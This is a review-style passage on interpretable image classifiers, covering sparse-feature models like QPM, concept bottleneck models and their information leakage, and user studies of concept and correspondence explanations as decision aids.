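| 3 | 2.1 | 91.6% |
| 4 | 1.5 | 89.5% |
| 5 | 1.0 | 85.3% |

If the bird's eye is hard to see, CHiQPM can return a group of species, such as "one of these black birds", and show which features they share. But the groups are larger than necessary. To include the true species 95% of the time, CHiQPM returned 9.1 species on average, compared with 2.4 for a standard method that collects the most probable species regardless of their features.

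### DINO-QPM: a short layer on a general-purpose network

In *DINO-QPM*, Zimmermann, Norrenbrock and Rosenhahn (2026) applied QPM to DINOv2, a large vision network that learned from images without labels. They left DINOv2 unchanged and trained a small additional network to turn its patch vectors into features for the task. Each class uses five of 50 features, as in QPM.

The model was 88.3% accurate on CUB and 94.0% on cars. Its CUB accuracy was the same with only four features per class and 40 in total. A dense layer on DINOv2's summary of the whole image reached 87.9% and 91.7%, respectively. These CUB photos were not cropped, which makes the task harder, and QPM with ResNet-50 scored 82.9% on them. In one example, Brewer's blackbird and the rusty blackbird share four features, and a feature on the beak helps separate them. Birdwatchers also use the beak to tell them apart.

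Zimmermann and colleagues report that 95.0% of the activation behind DINO-QPM's decisions falls on or just around the bird, compared with 82.9% for QPM. But these areas, like ProtoPNet's boxes, may contain information from elsewhere in the photo. The researchers think the method works best when patch vectors contain information about the whole photo, and they partly attribute its lower accuracy with some other networks to a lack of this information.

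### Features that mix several concepts

A feature that serves many classes may be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things, as QPM's features did when the training photos included both birds and cars. On ImageNet, each of QPM's 50 features serves 100 classes on average, and those classes may have no single property in common. Training only requires the feature to be strong for each of these classes, so a feature that responds to either red eyes or striped tails can suffice. The extra activation does little harm as long as the correct class still has the highest logit.

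Even the red-eye feature's label may be accurate only among similar birds. When Norrenbrock and colleagues compared only the two cowbirds, the feature's value rose by almost four times its average if annotators had marked a red eye. Across all 200 species, the feature was much less sensitive to red eyes because it also detected other things. They suggest that QPM's features generally have one meaning among similar classes and several across the whole dataset, but call this example anecdotal. If they are right, "red eye" fairly explains a choice between the two cowbirds but would be misleading in a comparison with a dissimilar species.

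MonoQPM is meant to separate these meanings after training. For each feature, Norrenbrock and colleagues take the correctly classified training photos from its classes. They record how much of each internal feature map was active, compress the record to a single number per photo and look for clusters of similar values. Each cluster counts as one concept, and a statistical criterion determines the number of clusters. They found an average of 2.6 concepts per feature on CUB, 2.4 on cars and 4.9 on ImageNet, so 50 ImageNet features contain almost 250 concepts. On the mixture of birds and cars, the method separated the two completely without information about which dataset each photo came from.

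Splitting the features removes some unjustified evidence for unlikely classes without changing the model's top label, so its accuracy stays the same. With one standard method for returning several likely labels, MonoQPM needed lists 66% as long as QPM's to include the correct ImageNet label 88% of the time.

This is evidence that the features were mixed, but not that people can understand the parts. A simpler method that split every feature into two groups of similar classes improved one measure of list length on CUB by almost the same amount as MonoQPM, though MonoQPM did better on another measure. The two methods' concepts also scored as equally coherent for birds in an automatic comparison of the image regions.

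When MonoQPM explains a single photo, the concept it reports depends partly on the label it is meant to explain. MonoQPM decides which concept of a feature is present by checking which of the feature's classes has the highest logit. Suppose a feature means "red eye" for cowbirds and "striped tail" for another group of species. If a cowbird has the highest logit among these classes, MonoQPM reports a red eye. When the label is wrong, MonoQPM may therefore report a wrong concept that matches it.

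### Short lists without given names

Of the researchers who developed these sparse layers, only Wong and colleagues tested whether people could predict a model's output from them. Norrenbrock and colleagues write that human studies of CHiQPM were outside the scope of their work. The evaluations of QPM, DINO-QPM and MonoQPM rely on automatic measures such as accuracy, the number of features and how clearly a feature switches on and off.

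These measures can give high scores to features that nobody understands. One of them, class-independence, is the share of a feature's activation that comes from classes other than its main one. PIP-Net's prototypes score 75.6% on CUB because they are specialised to particular classes, while QPM's features score 97.0%. But the features of the ordinary dense network score 98.0%, because a feature that responds to many unrelated things across species is also independent of any one class.

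The limit of five features per class has a similar weakness. Norrenbrock and colleagues base it on the psychologist George Miller's 1956 estimate that people can keep about seven items in mind. That estimate did not come from a test of image features, and the number of named concepts people can combine may differ from the number of items they can keep in mind.

People who already knew how the species differ named the features in the cowbird example by looking at the heatmaps. Someone without this knowledge would see "feature 7" and a bright spot near the eye, which could stand for the eye's colour, the shape of the head or the contrast between the eye and the feathers around it. The arithmetic is the same in every case, but each reading leads to a different prediction for a new photo. Norrenbrock and colleagues add that a feature may represent a real property that people have no word for,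 such as a distinctive pattern on the necks of black birds. They suggest giving these properties new names and teaching them to people.

When each class uses only a few features, a reader can check every number that enters a logit, see which features two classes share and perhaps foresee certain mistakes. Wong and colleagues' results suggest that people can make some use of unnamed features when there are few enough of them, at least in a network whose features are unusually clear. No one has tested whether people would do better with QPM's five features than with a sample from 39. Fewer features per class may not help if each feature is used for more classes and takes on more meanings. In MonoQPM's results, features used for more classes generally contained more concepts.

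## How many named concepts a person can combine

In a concept-based classifier, each feature has a name such as "white throat", so readers don't have to guess what it stands for. But a bird classifier of this kind may use more than a hundred concepts, and a concept's value may reflect more than the property it is named after.

### The concept bottleneck

The standard design comes from *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020). It splits the classifier into two functions:

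label = f(g(x))

The encoder, g, is a deep network that turns the photo x into one value per concept. The predictor, f, calculates the label from these values alone, so the concepts are a bottleneck that all the evidence has to pass through.

For *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) trained a small model of this kind to tell Le Conte's sparrow from the Savannah sparrow. The example below uses four of the model's six concepts, but the values and weights are invented.

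| Concept | Value in this photo | Weight for Le Conte's sparrow | Weight for Savannah sparrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-coloured eyebrow | 0.6 | 2 | −1 |
| Warm-coloured chest | 0.2 | 1 | −1 |
| White throat | 0.9 | −1 | 1 |
| Striped chest | 0.8 | −1 | 2 |
| **Logit** | | **−0.3** | **1.7** |

The label is Savannah sparrow, with a probability of about 88%. If the encoder had missed the stripes and given them a value of 0.1, the logits would have been 0.4 and 0.3, and the label would have changed to Le Conte's sparrow. A reader who can see the stripes in the photo could trace the mistake to that row, correct the value and recalculate the label. Being able to make such corrections is one of the design's main attractions.

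Koh and colleagues' own bird classifier is much harder to read. It uses 112 of CUB's attributes, so each species' logit is a sum of 112 terms and the predictor has 22,400 weights. Annotations of individual photos were unreliable, so the researchers took a majority vote for each species. If annotators had marked black wings in most photos of crows, the researchers labeled every crow as having black wings.

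The researchers compared three ways of training the two parts:

- Independent training teaches the encoder to match the annotated concepts and, separately, teaches the predictor to derive the label from the annotations.
- Sequential training starts with the same encoder but trains the predictor on the encoder's output, including its mistakes.
- Joint training adjusts both parts together to minimise label error + λ × concept error. A small λ favours correct labels over correct concepts.

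The table gives the results on CUB with λ = 0.01. The last row is for an ordinary network, from which the researchers tried to read the concepts after training.

| Training | Correct labels | Correct concept values |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 76.0% | 96.6% |
| Sequential | 75.7% | 96.6% |
| Joint | 80.1% | 96.9% |
| Ordinary network | 82.5% | 90.7% |

Joint training comes close to the ordinary network's accuracy, apparently without making the concepts less accurate. But in sequential and joint training, the predictor receives the encoder's unrounded scores instead of yes-or-no answers, and critics later found that these scores carry extra information.

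### Recognising 8, 16 or 32 concepts

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested 125 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk on explanations that have the same form as a concept bottleneck's last stage. The researchers made these explanations post hoc, by fitting a weighted sum of labelled objects to the predictions of an ordinary scene-recognition network. One explanation for "bedroom" has 37 terms. It adds 4.2 points for a bed, subtracts 1.5 for a coffee table and adds 0.2 for a carpet.

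Participants saw a photo with a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and marked each concept as present or absent. As they did, the interface added up the scores for four candidate classes. They then chose the class they thought the model had predicted. A separate group saw no concepts, only ten example photos for each class. Most participants saw ten photos, but those with 32 concepts saw five, because ten had proved too long and overwhelming.

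| Explanation | Participants | Median time per photo | Concepts recognised | Model's class predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 25 | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 25 | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 50 | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example photos | 25 | 11.6 seconds | not applicable | 60.0% |

Guessing would give 25% in the last column. "Concepts recognised" is the share of the concepts in a photo that people marked as present. It does not penalise marking absent concepts, so someone who marked every concept would score 100%.

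People with longer lists missed more concepts. They also spent less time on each one, about 1.4 seconds with 32 concepts compared with 2.2 seconds with eight, so haste may explain part of the increase in misses. Yet their predictions hardly got worse, probably partly because the additional concepts have small weights. Overlooking a carpet, for example, changes the score for "bedroom" far less than overlooking the bed.

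For the three concept groups, Ramaswamy and colleagues took the concepts each person had marked and counted the class with the highest total as that person's prediction. They had selected photos for which marking every concept correctly would always lead to the model's class, so all the errors in these groups came from concepts that people had judged differently from the dataset's annotators. Participants didn't have to multiply or add anything, so the study measures how well people recognise concepts but not how many they can combine.

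Concepts also gave little advantage over example photos. The largest difference was 4.8 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance because each group had 25 people and scores varied widely. People took less time with the example photos and could use them without checking a list.

### Where the limit of 32 comes from

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend that explanations use no more than 32 concepts, based mainly on what people said they preferred. Participants saw charts of how often explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts matched the model's prediction, and chose the version they liked best. Sixteen concepts was the most popular choice (33%), followed by eight (28%), 32 (21%), four (12%) and 64 (6%).

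Nearly three quarters of the participants therefore wanted 16 concepts or fewer, so a limit of 32 is higher than most of them preferred. It also does not mark a point where performance collapses. Recognition was already falling between 8 and 16 concepts, prediction was flat throughout, and the researchers did not test recognition with more than 32. They add that developers debugging a model may accept longer explanations than lay users.

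The result still counts against the 112 concepts in Koh and colleagues' bird model, and even more against some post-hoc methods that use over a thousand. Bogani and colleagues cite it as their reason for using only six.

### The photos behind the names

Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that a post-hoc explanation depends heavily on the photos used to produce it. They explained the same scene classifier with two collections of labelled photos, ADE20k and Pascal. The main concepts for "hockey arena" included a grandstand, a goal and an ice rink when they used ADE20k, but were a plaything and a road when they used Pascal. A method that names individual features gave about half of the 123 features it labelled very different names depending on the collection. For example, it labelled one feature a pool-table detector with ADE20k and a horse detector with Pascal.

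Such a list depends on the photos as well as the classifier. "Dog" was among the top concepts for "corn field" when the photos came from Pascal, where dogs are common, but not when they came from ADE20k, where dogs are rare. A concept bottleneck avoids this problem because its concepts and weights are part of the model. However, its designers can include only concepts that someone has annotated, and the encoder learns each one from the annotators' examples.

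The concepts in an explanation can be harder to learn than the class they explain, even though an explanation such as "bathroom, because of the toilet and the shower" suggests that the network finds the objects first. Ramaswamy and colleagues measured how well detectors could rank photos that contain a concept above those that do not, adjusting for how common each concept is. The median score was 7.6% for the objects and 37.5% for the scenes they were supposed to explain. For CUB, it was 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the species. All five main concepts for "bathroom" were harder to learn than "bathroom" itself.

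If a network recognises bathrooms more reliably than toilets, it probably does not rely on detecting toilets to recognise bathrooms. A reader who infers the class from the concepts may be following reasoning that the network never used.

The comparison favoured the classes, though, because the concept detectors were simple weighted sums on top of a general-purpose network, while the class scores came from networks trained to recognise those classes. Koh and colleagues trained their encoder on the concepts, and it reached an average F1 score of 0.92, where 1 would mean no missed concepts and no false alarms. So a network can learn CUB's concepts quite well, but it is still unclear whether it detects them one by one or recognises the species and infers the concepts from that.

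### What else a concept value can carry

*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) illustrates leakage with a classifier that has the concepts "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so the two concepts should not separate them. But suppose the encoder gives cats 0.95 for fur and 0.93 for tail, and gives dogs 0.93 for fur and 0.95 for tail. If the predictor's weights for "cat" are 50 on fur and −50 on tail, and the opposite for "dog", a cat's logits are 1 and −1, and the predictor gives "cat" a probability of 88%. A reader would see an animal with fur and a tail, and could not tell why the label was not "dog". Similarly, "striped chest" can have a value of 0.95 for one striped species and 0.90 for another.

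Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found strong evidence of this in knee x-rays. They trained models to grade arthritis from 0 to 3 using one concept instead of the usual ten. Predicting the grade from the concept's true value gave a typical error of 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept. Jointly trained models had an error of only 0.44 to 0.50, even though they were supposed to use only their own estimate of that concept. Using all ten concepts lowered the jointly trained model's error only slightly, to 0.42. Independently trained models did about as well as predictions from the true concept, as they should.

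An encoder can leak information even if it has never seen the labels. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues trained an encoder on handwritten digits to predict two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and then trained a predictor on its outputs to tell odd digits from even ones. They had removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so both concepts were false for every image. The predictor was still right 69% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The probability of "is a 4" depends on how far an image is from the boundary between fours and other digits, so it also contains information about which other digit the image might show.

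The effect of leakage on bird labels depends greatly on how the model is trained. Havasi and colleagues counted how often all 112 concepts were correct at once. "Soft" models pass on the encoder's unrounded values, while "hard" models pass on only a yes or no for each concept.

| Model | All concepts correct | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, sequential | 46.1% | 73.9% |
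| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, concepts predicted in turn | 81.4% | 81.7% |

With λ at 0.01, the model almost never gets the whole list of concepts right but usually names the right species. A list counts as a failure if even one of its 112 values is wrong, so this result makes the concepts look less accurate than they are. Koh and colleagues found about 97% of the individual values correct at the same setting. A reader would have more trouble noticing a problem with λ at 0.1, because that model's concepts are as accurate as the independent model's. Its labels are correct almost ten percentage points more often, but checking the concepts would not reveal where the extra accuracy came from.

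The sequential model scores only about one point higher than the independent one. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) recommends sequential training as a compromise that reduces leakage. These figures support that for birds, but the digit experiment shows that sequential training does not guarantee less leakage.

### Remedies and their price

Hard concepts remove the small differences that can carry hidden information in a soft model. They also remove useful information, such as which concepts exclude each other. An encoder that predicts each concept separately may give some probability to both a red wing and a black wing. Havasi and colleagues therefore predict the concepts in turn, so that each prediction can use the earlier ones. This made the concept predictions much more accurate and brought label accuracy to within one point of the best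 joint model.

However, their hard models are more difficult to follow by hand. The predictor is a small neural network, rather than a weighted sum, with 200 internal units, and the label is an average over 200 sampled lists of concepts. A reader can trust the names more but can't add up a column as they could in the sparrow example.

Havasi and colleagues add a side channel of unnamed yes-or-no features for tasks where the named concepts are not enough. They also calculate a completeness score, the share of the available information about the label that the named concepts contain. A score of 1 means that the named concepts are sufficient, and a low score means that much of the evidence is unnamed. The researchers can also average out the side channel so that the label depends only on the named concepts, but this reduces accuracy.

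Mahinpei and colleagues found that unnamed features do not reliably capture the information that the named concepts miss, and that concept values can share information even after training has removed the correlations between them. Even hard concepts, which take only yes-or-no values, leaked information when there were enough of them, including meaningless concepts that the researchers generated at random.

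### A defence of leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that researchers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. Annotators rarely provide every concept a task needs. When some are missing, a model that uses only the available ones will be inaccurate, and few people would use it.

In the main experiment, an independently trained bottleneck with only 22 of CUB's concepts was 47.6% accurate. A model with the same concepts and 500 unnamed features was 73.3% accurate and detected the concepts about equally well. During training, Espinosa Zarlenga also penalised labels that were still wrong after all the concepts were set to their true values, which encourages the predictor to keep using the concepts.

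To see whether it did, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights for each species in the two models. On average, 4.3 were the same. Two bottlenecks without unnamed features, trained from different starting points, shared 4.5. Without the additional penalty, the overlap was 2.0. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that people who consider the strict model interpretable have little reason to say the leaky one isn't. No one can test claims that leakage harms interpretability until critics define the term.

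Simulatability is one such definition, and the two models differ on it. The strict model's label depends only on 22 values, so a reader with the weights can recalculate it, even when it is wrong. The leaky model named the right species in at least a quarter of the photos where the strict one did not. In those photos, the unnamed features or their effect on training changed the answer, and a list of concepts would not show how. Matching the five largest weights does not rule this out, because hundreds of smaller ones can add up to more.

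In reply to a similar objection, Espinosa Zarlenga argues that partial explanations are still useful and that experts often give them too. This is reasonable for someone who mainly wants correct labels and a way to give the model hints, but less helpful to someone who wants to know why the model chose one species over another.

The position paper calls leakage "benign" under two conditions. The unnamed features must contain the label information that the concepts lack, and the information about each concept must stay in that concept's own value. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, proved that correcting a concept can still make predictions much worse when the second condition holds exactly and the first almost exactly. On CUB, they corrected 50 concepts one at a time in random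 orders. Even with the position paper's penalty, the average error rose above its uncorrected level at some point in 91.2% of these sequences. The increases were small, and another penalty reduced the share to 51.4%.

### From pixels to a concept

None of these remedies shows how the encoder arrives at a concept value. Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps to find which pixels the encoder used for "wing pattern" and "leg colour". The maps for wing pattern covered the whole bird, and those for leg colour did not mark the leg. Independently trained models had the same problem, so preventing the label from influencing the encoder did not make it use the right pixels. The evidence is limited to a few pictures, and the researchers acknowledge that saliency maps may not suit this kind of model.

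Koh and colleagues' results also suggest that the encoder uses more than the named part. They pasted birds onto new backgrounds, so that each species appeared in one type of place during training and another during testing. The bottleneck models got about 48% of labels wrong, compared with 63% for an ordinary network. But about 7% of the bottleneck models' concept values were wrong, twice as many as on the original photos. A wing is the same colour against any background, so some of the concept values probably depended on the background.

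The majority vote may encourage such shortcuts. When every crow is labelled as having black wings, the encoder has to predict black wings even in a photo that hides them, and it can do so by recognising a crow. The encoder's mistakes fit this explanation because they cluster in certain photos. If an encoder with 96.6% accuracy made its mistakes independently, it would get all 112 concepts right in about 2% of photos, but Havasi and colleagues found 48%. Mistakes would cluster this way if the encoder sometimes predicted the concepts of the wrong species, though blurred or partly hidden birds could have the same effect.

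When a classifier uses a short list of concepts and a simple predictor, a person can calculate how much "striped chest" contributes to "Savannah sparrow". They can also look at the bird to check whether its chest is striped. But they can't tell from a correct "striped chest" value of 0.8 whether the network detected the stripes, the species or the grass behind the bird.

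## Correspondence and concept classifiers as decision aids

A birdwatcher who consults a classifier wants to identify the bird, not to predict the classifier's label. Studies of decisions therefore measure how often people's final answers are correct. Ideally, they compare this accuracy with that of unaided people, people who see only the model's label, and the model alone.

### Predicting a model and deciding with its help

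In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested both tasks with the same system. A simulated model classified 24 photos of meals by whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients, and was right 75% of the time. It explained its answers with either four photos of similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

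In the first experiment, 183 people knew the true fat content and predicted the model's answer. They scored 64% with either type of explanation. In the second, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. They were right 46% of the time without the model, 68% with its recommendations and 74% with recommendations and explanations.

When the model was wrong, people who saw similar meals still gave the right answer 63% of the time, compared with 48% for those who saw ingredients. This difference did not appear in the prediction scores, and most people in the second experiment preferred the ingredient lists. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that a prediction task forces people to study the explanation, whereas someone making a decision can skip it and accept the recommendation. Even with explanations, people did no better than the model alone.

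### Matching patches in similar photos

Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, studied decisions with two inherently interpretable classifiers, EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr. Both label a photo by finding similar training photos:

1. A ResNet-50 network turns the new photo and every training photo into feature vectors. The classifier keeps the 50 training photos whose vectors point in the most similar direction to the new photo's vector.
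2. It divides each photo into 7 by 7 patches, matches patches of the new photo with patches of each training photo, and scores each training photo on five matched pairs.
3. It sorts the 50 photos by this score and chooses the most common label among the top 20.

A simpler classifier, kNN (k-nearest neighbours), skips the second step and picks the most common label among the 20 most similar whole photos.

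EMD-Corr starts the second step by calculating the distance between the two patches in each of the 49 × 49 = 2,401 possible pairs. It then uses the earth mover's distance, which treats one photo's patches as piles of earth and the other's as holes to fill. More important patches have larger piles or holes. The classifier looks for the plan with the lowest total cost:

cost = sum over all pairs of (distance between the patches × amount moved between them)

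The five pairs with the largest amounts become the explanation, and their share of the cost determines how the training photo ranks.

CHM-Corr first uses a separate network, trained to locate corresponding points in two pictures, to pair each of the new photo's 49 patches with a patch in a training photo. The classifier then drops the patches that contribute little to the overall resemblance and adds up the five highest similarities among the rest. Suppose one training photo has similarities of 0.82, 0.80, 0.77, 0.74 and 0.72, and another has 0.88, 0.71, 0.66, 0.62 and 0.60. The first photo ranks higher, with a total of 3.85 against 3.47, although the second contains the best single match. If 11 of the top 20 photos show cardinals, the label is "cardinal" with a confidence of 55%.

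The explanation shows up to five training photos of the predicted species, with boxes around the five matched patches in each. These matches helped produce the label, but a reader cannot derive the label from them because the display omits the other votes and the whole-photo comparison that selected the 50 candidates.

The matched patches may also lie on the background. When Nguyen and colleagues made CHM-Corr use five annotated body parts instead, its accuracy on CUB fell from 83.3% to 81.5%. The accuracy was 85.8% for the ordinary ResNet-50 classifier and 85.0% for EMD-Corr.

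### Judging labels with and without the boxes

Nguyen and colleagues recruited lay participants through the online research platform Prolific. After exclusions, 709 remained, about 60 for each combination of explanation and dataset. Each participant judged 30 predictions, about half of them wrong, in an agreement task. Unlike in HIVE, participants saw the name of the predicted class, the model's confidence and sample photos of the class. To test the effect of the boxes separately, two groups saw the same training photos as the EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr groups but without them.

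| Classifier and explanation | ImageNet | CUB |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no explanation | 81.6% | 65.5% |
| kNN, similar photos | 75.8% | 64.8% |
| EMD-Corr, photos without boxes | 77.7% | 64.1% |
| EMD-Corr, photos with boxes | 78.9% | 67.6% |
| CHM-Corr, photos without boxes | 77.6% | 65.7% |
| CHM-Corr, photos with boxes | 77.2% | 69.7% |

On CUB, people did significantly better with either kind of box than with any other display. CHM-Corr's users rejected 53.5% of its wrong labels, while people without explanations rejected 41.2% and kNN's users rejected 33.2%. CHM-Corr's users also rejected slightly more correct labels than people without explanations did, but the gain on wrong labels was about three times as large as this loss.

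Nguyen and colleagues suggest that EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr show more varied photos than kNN, and that boxes on irrelevant background make people doubt the label. The groups without boxes saw the same photos, so variety cannot explain why the boxes helped. Doubt about the label is a plausible reason, but the study did not test it.

On ImageNet, the boxes made no significant difference, and people who saw no explanation did best. Participants already knew most of the objects, and similar photos could mislead them. For example, all six people who saw no explanation rejected the label "cab" for a tow truck, but three of the six who saw EMD-Corr's photos accepted it. The comparison between classifiers is less reliable than the test of the boxes, because each classifier's users judged different photos and mistakes.

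The advantage on CUB also depends on how common errors are. On ordinary test photos, CHM-Corr is wrong about 17% of the time and ResNet-50 about 14%. If people accepted and rejected labels at the same rates as in the study, about 81% of their judgements would be correct with CHM-Corr and 83% with ResNet-50 without explanations. If they accepted every label, 83% and 86% would be correct. These are rough estimates, since people who expected fewer errors would probably reject fewer labels.

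Nguyen and colleagues therefore also tried leaving confident predictions to the model and asking people to judge only the rest. On ImageNet, this raised accuracy over the model alone by 2.5 percentage points for both CHM-Corr and ResNet-50, although ResNet-50's users saw no explanation. On CUB, it raised CHM-Corr's accuracy by 0.8 points to 86.3%, still below the 87.4% that ResNet-50 reached alone.

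### Comparing candidates and choosing patches

All the photos in these explanations show the predicted species, so even a wrong label comes with pictures of a similar bird. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *PCNN*, instead showed one training photo from each of the five most probable species. In a study of 60 people on CUB, this raised accuracy in the agreement task from 54.6% to 64.6%. The photos were a post-hoc explanation of an ordinary network, so seeing the alternatives helped people without teaching them any more about how the network had reached its label.

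Users can also test a label by changing what the model looks at. Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024) let people choose which patches CHM-Corr compared, but this did not always improve accuracy. In one example, the model mistook a cardinal for a summer tanager when it compared only body patches, but identified the bird correctly when a user added the beak.

The 18 participants, mostly graduate students in machine learning, made 1,400 decisions. They were right 73.6% of the time when they could choose patches and 72.7% when they could not, not a significant difference. They rejected about 60% of the wrong labels either way. Participants seem to have taken it as a sign that a label was correct if it didn't change when they changed the patches. They rejected only 52.6% of the wrong labels that stayed the same, compared with 65.4% when the model switched to the right species.

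### Changing concepts at blackjack

A concept bottleneck calculates its label from named concepts, and a user can correct a concept's value directly, which is called an intervention. Koh and colleagues had simulated interventions by replacing wrong values with annotations. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) studied what people do when they can intervene themselves.

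In one of two studies by Furby and colleagues, 104 lay people played 15 games of blackjack with a model that read pictures of the cards and suggested a move. Its concepts included the total of the player's hand and the dealer's first card. The study used an accurate model, which found the best move for 98.9% of test pictures, and an inaccurate one, which did so for 81.3% because its training cards had a different style of aces and sevens. For each model, one group saw only the suggested move and a second also saw the concepts. A third group could also change each concept with a slider from 0 to 1, which updated the suggestion at once, and a fourth had both sliders and saliency maps.

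The table shows how often people chose the best move according to a strategy guide. It leaves out the groups with saliency maps, which scored between 83% and 87%.

| What participants had | Accurate model | Inaccurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested move only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Move and concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Sliders, never used | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Sliders, used at least once | 83.8% | 84.3% |

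Seeing the concepts improved people's play, but the evidence is weak. The result was significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.042) but would not have been in a two-sided test. Interventions did not significantly improve accuracy. Everyone who had the accurate model would probably have done better by simply following it.

Only 23 of the 52 people with sliders used them. Furby and colleagues classified about two thirds of their 243 changes as exploration, such as moving a slider partway or changing the same concept repeatedly. The rest looked like corrections, which were much more common with the inaccurate model (72 of 159 changes) than with the accurate one (11 of 84). Over time, people made fewer changes to correct concepts but kept changing wrong ones, which suggests they had learned when intervening was worthwhile.

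People agreed with the model on 86.7% of the moves where they had intervened, compared with 77.1% of the others. Furby and colleagues interpret agreement as trust, and warn that some of that trust was misplaced because accuracy did not rise to match.

Each group had just 13 people, and Furby and colleagues further split the groups with sliders into those who used them and those who did not. Everyone played the first game unaided and chose the best move 74.4% of the time. No group continued without a model, so the later improvement could partly come from practice. Bogani and colleagues also object to the sliders because a card total either is or is not 15, so it is unclear what a value of 0.6 would mean.

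### Skin specialists and a second opinion

Furby and colleagues' other study showed ten photos of skin conditions to 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology, who had to tell malignant melanoma from seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model used 22 clinical concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", and classified seven of the ten photos correctly. All the participants could change the concepts, and half also saw saliency maps.

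Seven of the 12 specialists made at least one change. They diagnosed 78.6% of the photos correctly, compared with 78.0% for those who made none. The specialists did better than the model, which got 70% right, but there was again no unaided group, so we can't rule out that they would have done just as well without it.

When the specialists had intervened on a photo, they agreed with the model's original diagnosis 65.6% of the time, compared with 81.8% on the other photos. Furby and colleagues conclude that interventions helped people adjust their trust to the model's real accuracy. But the study cannot rule out that the specialists were more likely to change concepts when they already disagreed with the diagnosis.

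The specialists' changes generally made the concept values more accurate without improving the model's diagnoses. Furby and colleagues suspect that the model weighs concepts differently from people. This is a problem for anyone who uses the corrected diagnosis as a check. It also fits Verghese and colleagues' finding that correcting only some concepts can make a prediction worse.

### Two sparrows and four levels of help

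Bogani and colleagues ran a larger study that included unaided people. After exclusions, 342 participants, in four groups of 85 or 86, each classified ten photos as Le Conte's sparrow or Savannah sparrow. One group had no help, another saw the model's label, a third saw the label and six concepts, and the fourth could also change the concepts. The model was right for eight of each participant's ten photos. Nobody learned whether their answers were correct.

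Each concept appeared as a box, blue if the model had detected it and grey if not. The model used a value between −1 and 1 for each concept. Clicking a grey box set its value to 1, clicking a blue one set it to −1, and a second click restored the original value.

In an invented example with equal weights, the three concepts for Le Conte's sparrow have values of 0.4, −0.2 and 0.6, and count against the Savannah sparrow. The three concepts for the Savannah sparrow have values of −0.5 (crested head), 0.7 (white throat) and −0.3 (striped chest). The total is:

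−(0.4 − 0.2 + 0.6) + (−0.5 + 0.7 − 0.3) = −0.9

A negative total means Le Conte's sparrow. If a user sees stripes and clicks "striped chest", its value rises from −0.3 to 1, the total becomes 0.4 and the label changes to Savannah sparrow.

| What participants saw | All photos | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo only | 73% | 74% | about 69% |
| Photo and label | 79% | 85% | about 55% |
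| Photo, label and concepts | 82% | 90% | about 50% |
| Photo, label and concepts they could change | 83% | 89% | 60% |

The values marked "about" follow from the rounded averages and could be off by four or five percentage points.

Both groups with concepts did significantly better than unaided people (p = 0.016 and p = 0.005), while the group with only the label did not. But neither concept group did significantly better than the label-only group, so the study does not show that concepts helped people more than the label alone. Someone who always followed the model would have scored 80%, only slightly less than either concept group.

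The benefit came from photos the model had classified correctly. When the model was wrong, unaided people seem to have done best, although none of the differences between groups was significant. Seeing the concepts may have made people more willing to accept a correct label, but there is no sign that it helped them reject a wrong one.

### The people who changed the concepts

Participants who could change the concepts did so an average of 9.6 times over the ten photos. They changed 33% of the wrongly detected concepts and 5% of the correct ones, so they mostly used the boxes as intended but left most of the errors uncorrected. When Bogani and colleagues gave the model's last stage the annotated concepts, it labelled all 59 test photos of the two species correctly. A participant who set all six boxes correctly should therefore almost always have seen the right label.

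Thirty of the 86 people in this group (35%) never changed anything. Without them, the group's accuracy rises to 86%, and the difference from the label-only group's 79% is barely significant (p = 0.049). This comparison favours the interactive group, because people who click on boxes are probably more motivated, while the label-only group still includes its least engaged members.

Bogani and colleagues doubt that self-selection fully explains the result, because the same exclusion brought no comparable improvement in a second study, on emails. However, their supplementary results show an increase in both studies, which is the pattern more motivated people would produce. With the exclusion, the interactive group's odds of a correct answer rose from 1.98 to 2.69 times those of unaided people for birds, and from 1.65 to 2.04 times for emails.

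A comparison between photos provides better evidence. Participants were right on 88% of the photos for which they changed a concept and 79% of the others. The statistical model accounted for differences between people and between photos, and the gap remained when the model included only people who had changed a concept at least once, so general motivation cannot explain all of it. But people may have changed concepts mainly when they could see the markings clearly and already knew the answer.

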